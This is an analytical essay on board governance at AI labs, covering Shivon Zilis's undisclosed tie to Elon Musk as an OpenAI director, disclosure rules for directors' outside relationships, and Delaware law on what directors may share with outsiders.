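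If Brockman is right, Zilis told the chief executive and left at least one other director to find out from the press. OpenAI's board did not always learn what its chief executive knew. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reported Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said. Zilis testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about getting no notice of ChatGPT, and that this was the first worry she raised internally about Altman. She was entitled to complain, but she had withheld a material fact from the same board for longer than Altman withheld news of ChatGPT.

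### What "platonic" left out

Gold said the board let Zilis stay because her relationship with Musk was "platonic." That fits Zilis's account of the years from 2020, when she says she and Musk were not romantically involved, but it omits the encounter of about 2016. Brockman said he did not learn of the personal relationship until later, so either he did not ask about the past or she did not tell him.

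By 2026, both Musk and Zilis had testified that they lived together and had a romantic relationship. They had also had two more children. The reports of their testimony do not give a start date for the romantic relationship, so Zilis may have told Brockman the truth about their relationship as it was in July 2022.

In any case, the answer dealt with the less worrying part of the tie. An encounter six years earlier might have left no obligation, but two small children connect their parents for decades through money, custody and everyday contact, even if the parents were never a couple. Brockman already knew about the children when he accepted that the relationship was platonic.

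The tie also grew closer. Zilis at first described Musk as a donor, and under the original plan he would not necessarily be an active father. He later became one, and she testified that the family now spends a few hours a week together. A description of the tie that was accurate in July 2022 could have been out of date by the end of that year, but there is no report that the board arranged to ask again.

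### The vote to keep her

WIRED reported that several directors wanted to remove Zilis. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever persuaded them not to, and that "We actually had a board vote." Zilis, a witness from the opposite side of the lawsuit, also testified that the board considered whether she could stay and decided that she could.

Altman seems to have supported Zilis too. AIChief's *We are now discussing Shivon Zilis*, a repost of an entry from The Verge's live blog, reports that she stayed on the board because directors Altman, Brockman and Sutskever trusted her. MyJoyOnline also reported that Altman and Brockman wanted her to continue.

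According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, departures in 2023 cut the board from nine members to six, three of whom were founders. If the same nine were serving in mid-2022, there were five directors besides Zilis and the founders. Removing her by simple majority would have taken five votes, whether or not she voted. If the founders all backed her, all five of the other directors would have had to vote against her to remove her.

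WIRED did not name the directors who wanted Zilis out. Toner presumably voted, but the testimony of hers that Local News Matters and Robertson and colleagues reported covers Altman's candour and safety reviews, not Zilis. Counting Toner among the opponents would be a guess, as would counting Tasha McCauley, another non-executive director who helped remove Altman in November 2023. Brockman's account is the source for Sutskever's position in 2022.

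All three of Zilis's defenders were executives. Altman ran OpenAI, Brockman was its president and Sutskever was its chief scientist. A non-executive director's job includes supervising executives, so a process is flawed if they persuade the doubters to keep one of their own supervisors. They were also her friends. Brockman had known her for about a decade, and Zilis said that she, Altman and Brockman remained friends until at least 2023. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, eight months after she had left the board, she texted him that she cared about him "as a person first and foremost".

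Their friendship with her may have given them better evidence than the other directors had. They had worked with her since 2016 and had watched her deal with Musk at his worst. If she had been careless with OpenAI's secrets, they were the most likely to have noticed. But the friendship also gave them a reason to think well of her, and the other directors had no independent way to check.

### Her closeness to Musk as an argument for keeping her

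Brockman gave the jury a personal reason and a practical one, which was that Zilis helped manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever used this to persuade the others.

The argument is that her closeness to Musk was an advantage. This is somewhat plausible, since Musk had a huge audience and a grievance, and a director with no connection to him could not have calmed him down.

But she did not need a vote for that. From 2016 to 2020 she had advised OpenAI and carried messages to Musk without being a director. The board could have asked her to return to that role. She could still have spoken to Musk on OpenAI's behalf, but she would no longer have seen board papers or voted on matters he cared about. The founders may have feared that demoting her would anger Musk further, or hurt a friend who had done nothing wrong that they could identify. If so, their wish to keep Musk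 calm was already influencing who governed OpenAI, and conflict-of-interest rules exist to limit that sort of outside pressure.

### What the board required of her

None of the accounts of the vote mentions a condition, and neither Brockman's nor Zilis's reported testimony describes a recusal, a restriction on the papers Zilis received or a date for reviewing the decision. Zilis said she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board, but she described this as her own practice. Brockman said, "We trusted her to keep the Elon conflict under control," which suggests that Zilis was in charge of managing her own conflict.

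The Microsoft vote supports this reading. In October 2022, three months after the disclosure, Musk complained to Altman about OpenAI's valuation. Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad," and pointed out that Musk had turned down the equity OpenAI offered him, according to an exchange in Wang's live updates. Altman therefore knew that Musk objected to how OpenAI was raising money, and that one of the directors who would vote on Microsoft's next $10 billion had children with Musk. She still took part in the vote, and voted in favour. If the board had told her to stay out of matters in which Musk had a strong interest, this vote would have been one of the clearest cases.

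The same board handled financial conflicts of interest more carefully. While Zilis was a director, OpenAI considered a large energy agreement with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Both men disclosed their interests to the board, so the other directors could examine the deal knowing who stood to gain, and neither man voted. Zilis still disliked the proposal, which she called "super out of left field", because Helion had not shown that it could produce energy at scale.

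Brockman also took a harder line on Adam D'Angelo, another director and Quora's chief executive. After Quora launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT, Brockman supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least having him recuse himself from some matters. D'Angelo stayed. His case differed from Zilis's because Quora was already selling a competing product, while OpenAI knew of no rival AI lab of Musk's in July 2022. Even so, there is no sign that anyone proposed recusal or any other step short of removal for Zilis.

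Several questions would have told the board more than whether the relationship was platonic:

- Did the confidentiality agreement cover only the children, or also Musk's business plans?
- Did Musk support the family financially?
- What had she told Musk about OpenAI since he left the board in 2018?
- Would she tell the board at once if Musk began work on a competing lab, or resign if she could not?

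Neither witness is reported as saying that anyone asked them, though a director might have asked in private. The last question would have been the easiest to ask, because it didn't require her to reveal anything about her family.

### Judging the decision in 2022 and in hindsight

The directors had respectable reasons to keep Zilis. Musk had left the board more than four years earlier. Altman had kept Musk informed for part of that time, so the founders can hardly have thought all contact with him was dangerous. Nobody has produced a complaint from 2022 that Zilis had leaked board business. Dismissing her over who had fathered her children would also have been harsh if her conduct had been good.

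The board also had two warnings. The first was that Zilis had hidden a serious tie until a news organisation forced her to disclose it, which showed the board that she would put a promise to Musk ahead of telling OpenAI. The second was that a competing lab under Musk was foreseeable. In November 2017 he had wanted to build a "world-class AI lab" inside Tesla, and had offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board as part of the plan. Altman therefore knew from his own experience that Musk might compete with OpenAI, and he knew that Zilis had been working for Musk when Musk made the offer.

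Given what the board knew in 2022, its decision to keep her was defensible, but it should have required her to stay out of decisions affecting Musk and to report any competing venture. Those conditions would have done OpenAI little harm, and she could have kept calming Musk down.

By February 2023 Altman had heard about Musk's rival company and, according to Zilis's deposition, he was the one who raised it with her. This was the second time in about seven months that OpenAI had learned something important about Musk and its own director from someone other than her. A duty to report might not have produced an earlier warning, since she also owed Musk confidentiality as his employee. But it would at least have obliged her to resign when she learned of the plan, instead of when the news reached Altman.

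Lopatto called Brockman and the board "incredibly naive" for keeping Zilis. That judgement relies partly on hindsight, because Lopatto draws on emails and notes from 2017 and 2018, many of which Zilis had sent only to Musk's side and the directors had never seen. The charge is fairer for the assurance that the tie was "platonic", which came from an interested person and which Brockman seems to have accepted without checking.

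OpenAI's case at the trial is in tension with the board's decision to keep Zilis. On the day Brockman described trusting her, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did". If Savitt meant her years as a director, Brockman and Sutskever had persuaded the board to keep a director who had been passing information to Musk. If he meant only the years before 2020, the founders had known about this and used her to reach Musk, and had then given her a vote on the board.

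## How boards find out about directors' outside ties

A board usually learns about a director's outside ties from the director. Companies and charities ask directors to fill in a questionnaire each year, and at listed companies the process ends with the board formally deciding whether each director is independent. The whole process depends on what directors choose to report. When a director stays silent, as Zilis did about the father of her twins, the other directors may not find out until a journalist uncovers the tie.

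### From the questionnaire to the finding of independence

A disclosure questionnaire is a form on which directors list their outside jobs, holdings, family members and dealings with the organisation. Company lawyers call it a D&O ("directors and officers") questionnaire. Candidates commonly fill one in before they join, and sitting directors do so once a year.

US charities have a tax reason to use a disclosure questionnaire. They must report certain relationships among their leaders to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and must make a "reasonable effort" to find out about them. The IRS's guidance, *Form 990 Part VI*, gives the example of a questionnaire that a charity sends every year to each officer, director, trustee and key employee, with the official definitions attached and a space for a signature. Public Counsel's *Sample Independent Governing Body Policy* (2026), a template from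 a Los Angeles legal charity, has the stated purpose of helping a nonprofit answer the questions on its tax return. A lab that relied only on such a form could easily fail to ask about competitors.

Even a false written answer can protect a charity. In one IRS example, a large donor proposes two people for a grant, and the charity asks whether they have a family or business relationship with the donor. The donor replies in writing that they don't. The charity has then made a reasonable effort, "whether they actually are interested persons or not", so it has little legal reason to investigate further.

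Staff often send directors their answers from last year to correct, which saves time, but directors may leave in a "no" that is no longer true. Many conflict policies therefore also require directors to report changes as they happen. Without this duty, a director who signs the form in January and starts dating a rival's chief executive in February could go eleven months without being asked about it. Even with the duty, the director has to recognise that the relationship matters without a form to prompt them.

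Lawyers check directors' questionnaire answers against earlier forms, public filings and payment records. This can catch a forgotten directorship but is much less likely to reveal a private tie. Lawyers can search the accounts for payments to a director's partner's company only if they know who the partner is, and no public register lists friendships. In *Why Can't We be Friends?* (2024), the law firm BCLP warned companies against relying on questionnaires alone.

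At a listed company, the board makes the final decision on which directors are independent. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI, made this decision before its share sale. Business Reporter noted that SpaceX's board had reviewed whether Google's investment and commercial ties compromised the independence of Donald Harrison, a Google executive who has been a SpaceX director since 2015. The company listed Harrison as independent, although Google's AI models compete with xAI's. People can disagree with that finding, but the directors could discuss the tie only because they knew who employed Harrison.

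### What the rules ask about

Most larger US charities file Form 990, a yearly tax return that the public can generally inspect, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025). On line 2 of Part VI, the charity states whether any officer, director, trustee or key employee had "a family relationship or a business relationship" with any other person in those roles. The form's glossary limits family to spouses, ancestors, siblings, children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, plus the spouses of siblings and of those descendants.

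Line 2 of Part VI of IRS Form 990 covers ties between a charity's insiders, so a director's tie to someone outside the charity does not belong there, however close it is. The business relationships it covers include employment, unusual transactions worth more than $10,000 in a year, and shared ownership of more than 10% of the same business, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Disclosure of Key Relationships*. Charities need not report privileged relationships, such as those between lawyer and client or doctor and patient.

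Line 12 is broader. The charity states whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors must disclose each year "interests that could give rise to conflicts", and whether it monitors and enforces the policy. The quoted words could cover almost any tie, but federal tax law does not require a charity to have such a policy, and each charity that adopts one writes its own definition. The IRS's sample policy for new charities covers only financial interests, such as owning part of a company that does business with the charity.

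The form also has its own test of independence. A director fails it by working for the charity for pay or by earning more than $10,000 from it as a contractor. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a director also fails if they or a family member took part in a transaction that must be reported on Schedule L, which covers loans, grants and other dealings with insiders. For some of those dealings, the IRS also treats former directors, large donors and the donors' employees as insiders, so a director who works for a large donor can appear on the schedule, but only if money or some other benefit changes hands.

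Companies that sell shares to the public follow Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a securities rule reproduced in eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*. A company must describe any transaction above $120,000 that it takes part in and in which a "related person" has "a direct or indirect material interest". Related persons are directors, board nominees, executive officers, large shareholders and the immediate family of anyone in these groups. Immediate family means children, stepchildren, parents, step-parents, spouses, siblings and in-laws, as well as "any person (other than a tenant or employee) sharing the household".

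Under Item 404, a director does not have a material interest in a deal merely because they sit on the other company's board, or because they and their relatives own less than 10% of it. The company must also describe how it reviews such deals, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, require this even from a company with no deals to report. A company registering its first share sale must report deals going back three fiscal years, so Anthropic had to do this in 2026.

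The related-person disclosure rule is easy to apply to spouses because nobody has to judge how much a marriage affects a director's decisions. In January 2025, Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, to work on safety strategy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. Amodei is also a director, so Karnofsky is a related person, and Anthropic must disclose his pay if it exceeds $120,000.

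Stock exchanges leave more to the board's judgement. Under New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) listing rules, a director is independent only if the board "affirmatively determines that the director has no material relationship with the listed company". Some ties, such as a recent job at the company, rule out independence automatically. Several of these bars extend to immediate family, which for the NYSE includes anyone who shares the director's home, except domestic employees.

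Nasdaq, the exchange that Anthropic chose for its shares, words its general test differently. The board must decide whether a director has a relationship, with the company or with anyone else, that would interfere with their independent judgement.

Apart from that general test, these rules mostly cover financial dealings between an organisation and its insiders, which makes sense for preventing self-dealing. But a director can tell a competitor about an unreleased model without any payment, so they can fill in every form correctly without disclosing the tie that a lab most needs to know about.

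### A director who has children with a rival's chief executive

Suppose a non-executive director has two children with a man who once sat on the same board and now runs a competing lab. The parents have never married, and they live apart. None of the specific definitions requires her to report her tie to him.

Line 2 of Form 990 covers family and business relationships among a charity's current insiders, such as its directors. Zilis's tie to Musk, the father of her children, did not belong there in any year that she was an OpenAI director. Musk had left the board about two years before she joined, and the form's glossary counts a spouse as a relative but not an unmarried partner. If he had still been a director while she worked for his company, OpenAI would have had to report her job as a business relationship, but not the children.

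Item 404 counts a director's children as immediate family, but not necessarily their father. SEC staff interpret the list of relatives narrowly. For example, they no longer count a man as a son-in-law after he divorces the director's daughter. By the same logic, a director's ex-husband would probably not count either, even if they were raising children together.

The NYSE test also allows the board to find the director independent, because her children's father has no relationship with the listed company. The exchange is mainly concerned with independence from management, and having children with a competitor doesn't make her more lenient towards the lab's own executives. The board of a Nasdaq-listed company could decide that the tie would interfere with her judgement, but only if it knew about the tie.

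The answers change if the parents move in together and the lab starts buying computing power from the father's company.

| Rule | Living apart, no dealings | Sharing a home, no dealings | Sharing a home, and the lab buys from his company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990, line 2 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable on line 2, though Schedule L may cover the purchase because he is a former director |
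| Item 404 | Not reportable | Not reportable, because there is no transaction | Reportable above $120,000 if he has a material interest in the deal |
| NYSE independence test | No automatic bar | No automatic bar | She cannot count as independent if yearly payments exceed $1 million or 2% of his company's revenue, whichever is greater |

The middle column is the most worrying for an AI lab because the specific reporting rules would not apply even if the two parents talked about the lab every evening.

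Her duty of loyalty may require her to disclose more. If the board discusses the rival's products or considers suing it, she should tell the other directors about the father before taking part. But she decides when disclosure is needed, and she may sincerely believe she can keep her board work and her private life separate.

A lab can find out about many of these ties by writing its own question. It could ask directors whether they work for another AI developer, own a significant part of one or plan to start one, and whether the same is true of anyone they live with, have children with or share money with. The question is intrusive, but a director can answer it with a name and an employer, without describing the relationship. A director who had promised someone secrecy would have to choose between getting permission to answer and declining the seat.

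### Social ties among independent directors

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tried to measure how many formally independent directors of Fortune 100 companies were close to the chief executives they supervised between 1996 and 2005. They first applied the conventional test of independence, which excludes directors with financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. They then compared the biographies of directors and chief executives for links such as a shared university, military service, home region, academic field or industry. They counted a director with at least two of these links as socially dependent.

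Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards were independent by the conventional test, but only 62% were independent when social ties were also counted. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results.

Those links are only a rough measure of friendship. Two people from the same region who both studied economics may never have met outside a board meeting, while close friends may share none of these links. Some of the extra pay that Hwang and Kim found may also be for useful contacts rather than a favour from friends, because a well-connected chief executive will tend to have more in common with directors. In *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2013) found that chief executives were paid about $17,000 more for each additional connection to an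 executive or director at another company. They found no link between this premium and weak governance, and concluded that companies were paying for the contacts.

In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) used shared jobs, education and outside activities to trace ties between directors and chief executives at US companies in the S&P 1500. Powerful chief executives were more likely to get new directors they already had ties to. To help separate the effect of these ties from other differences between companies, Fracassi and Tate looked at board changes that followed directors' deaths and retirements, and found that ties to the chief executive reduced a company's value. Companies with more of these ties also made more acquisitions that destroyed value.

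Other evidence suggests that friendly boards can help. *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (Schmidt, 2015) found that social ties between the chief executive and directors were associated with better stock-market reactions to a takeover when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and with worse reactions when the chief executive needed close supervision. A chief executive may be more willing to discuss a doubtful plan with a friend. OpenAI's founders made a related argument for Zilis, saying they thought her closeness to Musk was useful.

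These studies concern directors who are close to management, so they are evidence about weak supervision rather than leaks to outsiders. The ties they count were not secret, since Hwang and Kim could find them in biographies, and a board could have done the same. Their 25-point gap reflects how much the usual definition of independence leaves out and doesn't measure how often directors lie about their ties.

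Courts sometimes look more closely than exchanges do. Tesla lists most of its nine directors as independent under Nasdaq's standards, according to The Star's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026). In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package, partly because the board that approved it in 2018 lacked independence. A higher court restored the pay in December 2025, holding that cancelling the whole package was too extreme a remedy. The finding about the board is still a useful warning because it followed a trial with sworn testimony and internal documents, and a board's yearly review has nothing comparable.

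### The friendship James Craigie concealed

James Craigie gave a false answer on the questionnaire as a director of Church & Dwight, a maker of household products. He had been the company's chief executive until 2015. He became eligible to count as independent under NYSE rules in 2019, and stockholders elected him as an independent director every year until 2022.

According to the SEC's complaint, as described in Foley & Lardner's *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* (2024), Craigie and his wife had been friends with a senior executive and the executive's wife since at least 2017. The company's questionnaire gave examples of relationships that might matter, including banking, consulting, charitable and family ties, but not friendship. The form made clear that the list was incomplete, and Craigie answered no to a question about whether he had "any other relationship" with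 the company or its management.

Craigie and the executive were close friends. The SEC's summary, *James R. Craigie* (2024), describes six trips across eight countries on five continents, and more than $100,000 that Craigie spent on the executive's travel. Craigie told the executive to keep quiet about the trips because he did not want to seem biased in favour of the executive's promotion to CEO.

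In 2022 the company's chief executive told the board that he was thinking of retiring, and the directors began looking for a successor. Craigie passed confidential details of the search to his friend, the executive. He then recommended an outside candidate without telling the board that the candidate and the friend were former colleagues. Craigie and the friend also discussed how the friend might later succeed the candidate. The board did not know about the friendship, which affected both the confidentiality of its search and the advice it received.

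The company discovered the relationship in February 2023 and set up a special committee to investigate. The board decided that Craigie had broken his duties of confidentiality and candour and was not independent. When the SEC began its own inquiry, the company told Craigie not to contact the executive. He sent the executive a letter about the case anyway, with an instruction to destroy it after reading. In September 2024, without admitting or denying the allegations, Craigie agreed to pay $175,000 and accept a five-year ban from serving as a director or officer of any public company.

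Foley & Lardner considered the facts too extreme to show where ordinary friendship starts to threaten independence. The firm advised directors to report more than they think necessary, because the SEC can now treat a false questionnaire answer as the cause of a misleading statement to investors. Insurance may not cover the legal bills.

The case is a limited deterrent for AI labs because the SEC relied on the rules for proxy statements, the documents public companies send to stockholders before a vote. OpenAI was not public while Zilis was a director, and sent none. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so a false answer from one of its directors carries more risk.

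Church & Dwight's question would also have missed Zilis's tie to Musk, because it asked about relationships with the company and its management, and by 2020 Musk was not part of OpenAI or its management. A director in her position could truthfully have given the same answer that got Craigie into trouble.

### What OpenAI's board knew about Larry Summers

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reported that Summers was nominated because of his deep connections to Wall Street and Washington. He helped conduct the internal review of Altman's firing.

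In November 2025, a US House committee released emails between Larry Summers and Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. On November 17, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and would step back from public commitments. He resigned from OpenAI's board two days later (Hutchinson, 2025, *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*). The board thanked him and said it respected his decision.

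OpenAI's directors could have learned of Larry Summers's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein through a simple news search before they appointed him in November 2023. Six months earlier, The Wall Street Journal had described dinners between the two men, using Epstein's own documents. *Summers resigns from OpenAI board following release of Epstein emails* (Stieber, 2025) reports that Summers had expressed regret about the association before the emails came out.

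It is not known whether anyone asked Summers about Epstein. Lawyers at the Musk trial made some of the discussion about his appointment public in 2026, when they introduced a text thread from November 21, 2023. GeekWire reported that Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to three Microsoft executives. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night. Smith was worried about Summers's temperament, and the messages GeekWire described do not mention Epstein.

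People in the same thread carefully checked candidates for a different kind of tie. Nadella testified that he had objected to two other candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Microsoft, an outside investor, was screening candidates for conflicts with its own business. The directors then in office were not part of this conversation and may have asked Summers other questions, but OpenAI has not published any record of their vetting and did not answer Stieber's request for comment.

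The board probably knew, or could easily have found out, that Summers had spent time with Epstein, but it probably did not know what the emails contained. Fortune (2025) reported that Harvard, which had already investigated, "reopened" its inquiry after the emails showed how friendly the two men had remained long after Epstein's guilty plea. A lab choosing a director within days was unlikely to have known more than Harvard did.

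Summers's case differs from Zilis's because Epstein died in 2019, four years before Summers became a director, and so could not receive OpenAI's secrets or benefit from its decisions. The relationship raised questions about Summers's judgement and OpenAI's reputation, but it was not a conflict of interest with a living outside stakeholder. Form 990, Item 404 and the NYSE rules would not have required him to report it. To learn about such relationships, a lab has to ask candidates directly whether anything in their past could embarrass it.

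### Ties that nobody exposes

Neither the SEC nor Foley & Lardner explains how Church & Dwight found out about Craigie. Reporters learned Zilis's secret from court documents, and the Summers emails came out because Congress obtained papers from Epstein's estate. There is no sign that a routine questionnaire exposed the tie in any of the three cases.

Any estimate of how common hidden ties are has a selection problem, because a tie that a director conceals and nobody exposes appears in no dataset. Suppose researchers found ten concealed ties among the directors of large technology companies. The total would be about 20 if half of all such ties came to light and about 1,000 if only one in a hundred did, and researchers couldn't tell which from the ten known cases alone.

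The known ties probably involve more famous people, and perhaps more harm, than the hidden ones. Reporters are more likely to investigate a director connected to Musk than one connected to an obscure investor, and companies are more likely to investigate after something has gone wrong. A board that studied only the known cases could overestimate the damage a typical hidden tie does and still underestimate how many there are.

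Researchers have found a partial way around this problem for corporate fraud. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under closer scrutiny, whether or not anyone already suspected them. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) compares how much fraud emerged at those companies with how much emerged elsewhere, and estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light.

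No comparable shock has exposed directors' private ties. The Musk trial came closest for AI labs, because it forced OpenAI's current and former directors to hand over years of messages and answer questions under oath. But it covered one organisation, and the lawyers were looking for evidence about Musk's claims, not trying to list all the directors' relationships. A lab could run a small check itself by choosing a few directors at random each year and, with their consent, having an outside investigator verify their answers about outside ties. Random selection would also reach directors whom nobody has a reason to suspect.

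## What a director may lawfully tell an outsider

A director who has disclosed a tie to an outsider still has to decide what to tell that outsider. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law mostly governs that choice. Judges of the state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, developed the rules case by case, usually when a company fell out with an investor who had a representative on its board.

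Directors need permission from the rest of the board before they profit from the company's secrets, whether by using them or by passing them to an outsider, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016). Companies often write broader bans into their codes of conduct. The main exception to the permission rule is for certain investors who have put a director on the board, and most of the cases are about how far this exception extends.

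### Why directors see almost everything

Delaware judges call a director's right to company information "essentially unfettered in nature". All the directors are legally responsible for managing the company, and they can't do that if a board majority decides what each may read. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, Laster (2013) quoted an earlier ruling that a company cannot "pick and choose" which directors get which information.

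The right covers legal advice too. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer secret, even in court. Delaware treats a company and its directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers, so the company can't use the privilege against a director for advice it received while that director was in office. A director can sometimes see older advice as well, depending on whether the director needs it to do the job now, as Fioravanti (2024) explained in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*. In 2021 the court refused older advice to people who wanted it for a private lawsuit.

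At an AI lab, a director with a friend at a rival can normally read the same safety results, hiring plans and legal memos as the rest of the board.

### When a board may withhold information

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of OTK Associates, its largest single common stockholder. In March 2013, OTK said it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then worked on a deal that would transfer a Miami Beach hotel to an investment group controlled by one of them, and could leave that group with about 32% of the common stock. When Kalisman asked for information, he was told that nothing was planned. On March 29 he received eleven documents, several of them more than eighty pages long, for a meeting the next day. The board approved the deal, and Kalisman was the only director to oppose it.

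Kalisman sued and asked for the legal advice behind the deal. Laster ruled that he could have the advice given before March 30, the day the other directors openly formed a committee without him. They had misled Kalisman until then, so Laster refused to let them claim that Kalisman had become an opponent any earlier.

The ruling lists three ways to limit a director's access to legal advice. The director can agree to a limit in advance. The board can openly appoint a committee that excludes the director and hires its own lawyers. Or the board can withhold advice once the director and the company are so clearly opposed on a matter that the director can't reasonably expect the company's lawyers to represent both.

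A board cannot withhold information from a director merely because it suspects he will misuse it. The other Morgans directors said Kalisman would use the information to harm the company, and Laster answered that the law presumes good faith and that the company could sue Kalisman if he did. Concrete evidence of an improper purpose might have changed the result. In a 2006 case, the court found that a director had an improper purpose for seeking information because he represented a stockholder who wanted to sell and because he would earn a percentage of the sale price.

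Under these rules, OpenAI's board could not have quietly stopped sending Zilis papers in July 2022 because some directors were uneasy about Musk. It could have openly set up a committee without her for matters that affected him, or asked her to agree to limits.

### Sharing with the investor that appointed the director

Since 1992, Delaware courts have let some directors pass what they learn to an investor. Venture capital funds and controlling stockholders appoint directors partly to monitor the company. A fund manager who hears bad news at a board meeting will also remember it when managing the fund because, as judges put it, the manager has "only one brain".

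*Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000) shows the exception in its strongest form. Webasto AG owned half of a car sunroof maker and had the right to choose one of its directors. It chose its own chief executive, Kortüm. Before he inspected the sunroof company's records, the company wanted him to promise not to tell Webasto AG anything about them. According to Fioravanti, the court found this condition unreasonable. Unless his two roles conflicted, Kortüm's duty to Webasto AG required him to tell it what he found. The court saw no such conflict and gave Webasto AG the same access as Kortüm. The decision was still a precedent in 2024, when Fioravanti relied on it.

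Laster stated the rule more generally in *Kalisman*, writing that when a stockholder designates a director, and everyone understands that the director represents that stockholder, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The outcome didn't depend on this rule, because Kalisman had promised not to share privileged material with OTK. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) objected that the rule seemed to conflict with a 1993 statement by another Delaware judge. Later Delaware judges nonetheless followed Laster. In 2018 the court let the controlling stockholder of the broadcaster CBS see the same legal advice as the directors affiliated with it, because one of those directors, Shari Redstone, was the stockholder's main decision-maker.

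Laster (2023) gave the fullest explanation in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*. FairXchange ran a futures exchange. Two venture funds owned about 15% of it, and together with the other preferred stockholders they had the right to fill one of its three board seats. They chose Ira Weiss, who also managed the funds. In October 2021 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase offered to buy FairXchange for $285 million, and soon raised its offer to $330 million. Weiss wanted to hire a banker and look for other buyers. The other two directors began leaving him out. On December 7 he formally demanded documents about the deal, and the next day other preferred stockholders removed him from the board.

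After the sale, the funds asked the court to set a fair price for their shares. FairXchange refused to give them legal advice from Weiss's time as a director and told them to destroy any they already had. Laster ordered FairXchange to produce the documents because it could never reasonably have expected to keep secrets from Weiss or the funds he managed. FairXchange could have prevented this by making a confidentiality agreement, openly forming a committee, or clearly warning Weiss that it now regarded him as an opponent on the sale, but it had done none of these.

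The funds gained little from the documents. Morris James' *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* (2024) reports that after a trial in the same case, the court used the deal price as the "least bad" measure of the company's value.

These rulings still limit how an appointed director may share or use information. Laster warned that such directors share it at their own risk and are liable if they use it, or let the investor use it, for an improper purpose. The investor also may not pass it on to others.

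### When an investor's employee joins the board

The exception is narrower than it sounds, as a case involving the investor Carl Icahn shows. Icahn's funds owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing technology, and opposed its $8 billion purchase of a cancer-testing company. In 2023 the funds nominated three candidates for Illumina's board, and stockholders elected one, Andrew Teno, who worked for another of Icahn's companies. Teno gave Icahn confidential board papers, including legal advice, and the funds used them to draft a lawsuit against Illumina's directors.

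Fioravanti ruled that Teno had no right to share the papers and struck the passages based on them from the lawsuit. A director may share such papers with a stockholder that can put him on the board, by contract or by its own votes. He may also share them with a stockholder that he controls or serves as a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to put its interests first. Teno met neither test because the funds had only nominated him and he was an ordinary employee of a related company. Fioravanti did not rule out other exceptions.

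Teno had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which banned sharing confidential information. He pointed out that he had told a fellow director over dinner that he passed Icahn "the important stuff", and that nobody objected. Fioravanti was not persuaded, partly because soon after the dinner Illumina added notices to its online board portal saying everything there was confidential.

Icahn's funds tried to appeal before the case was over. In April 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal at that stage in *Icahn Partners LP v. Francis deSouza* (2024), and it did not decide whether Fioravanti had set the right limit.

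At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of the company, so on this reasoning those directors may share the company's information with the Foundation. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of the company but appoints none of its directors, so a director could not rely on the exception to share information with Microsoft. Microsoft can still receive whatever its contracts with OpenAI entitle it to.

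### Telling a possible investor to stay away

*Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012) concerned the purpose of a director's disclosure to an outsider. Simon Michael represented two classes of preferred stock on the board of Shocking Technologies, a private company that was running out of money. According to Noble, he wanted another board seat for investors who shared his aims. He gave damaging confidential information to the only remaining potential investor and tried to talk that investor out of funding the company.

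Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director* (2012) describes two ways that Michael, a director, could have benefited from giving an investor information about the company. If the investor held back, the company would become desperate for money. If the investor went ahead, the information would help it get a better deal. The company would lose in both cases, and the court found that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty. A director can breach this duty in good faith, and Michael may have sincerely believed he was helping the company.

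The investor put in $3 million despite Michael's efforts, and the company received another $10 million a few months later. The court found no damages and ordered Michael to pay only nominal filing costs, not the company's legal fees. It worried that boards could use large penalties as a "hammer" against directors who disagree with the majority.

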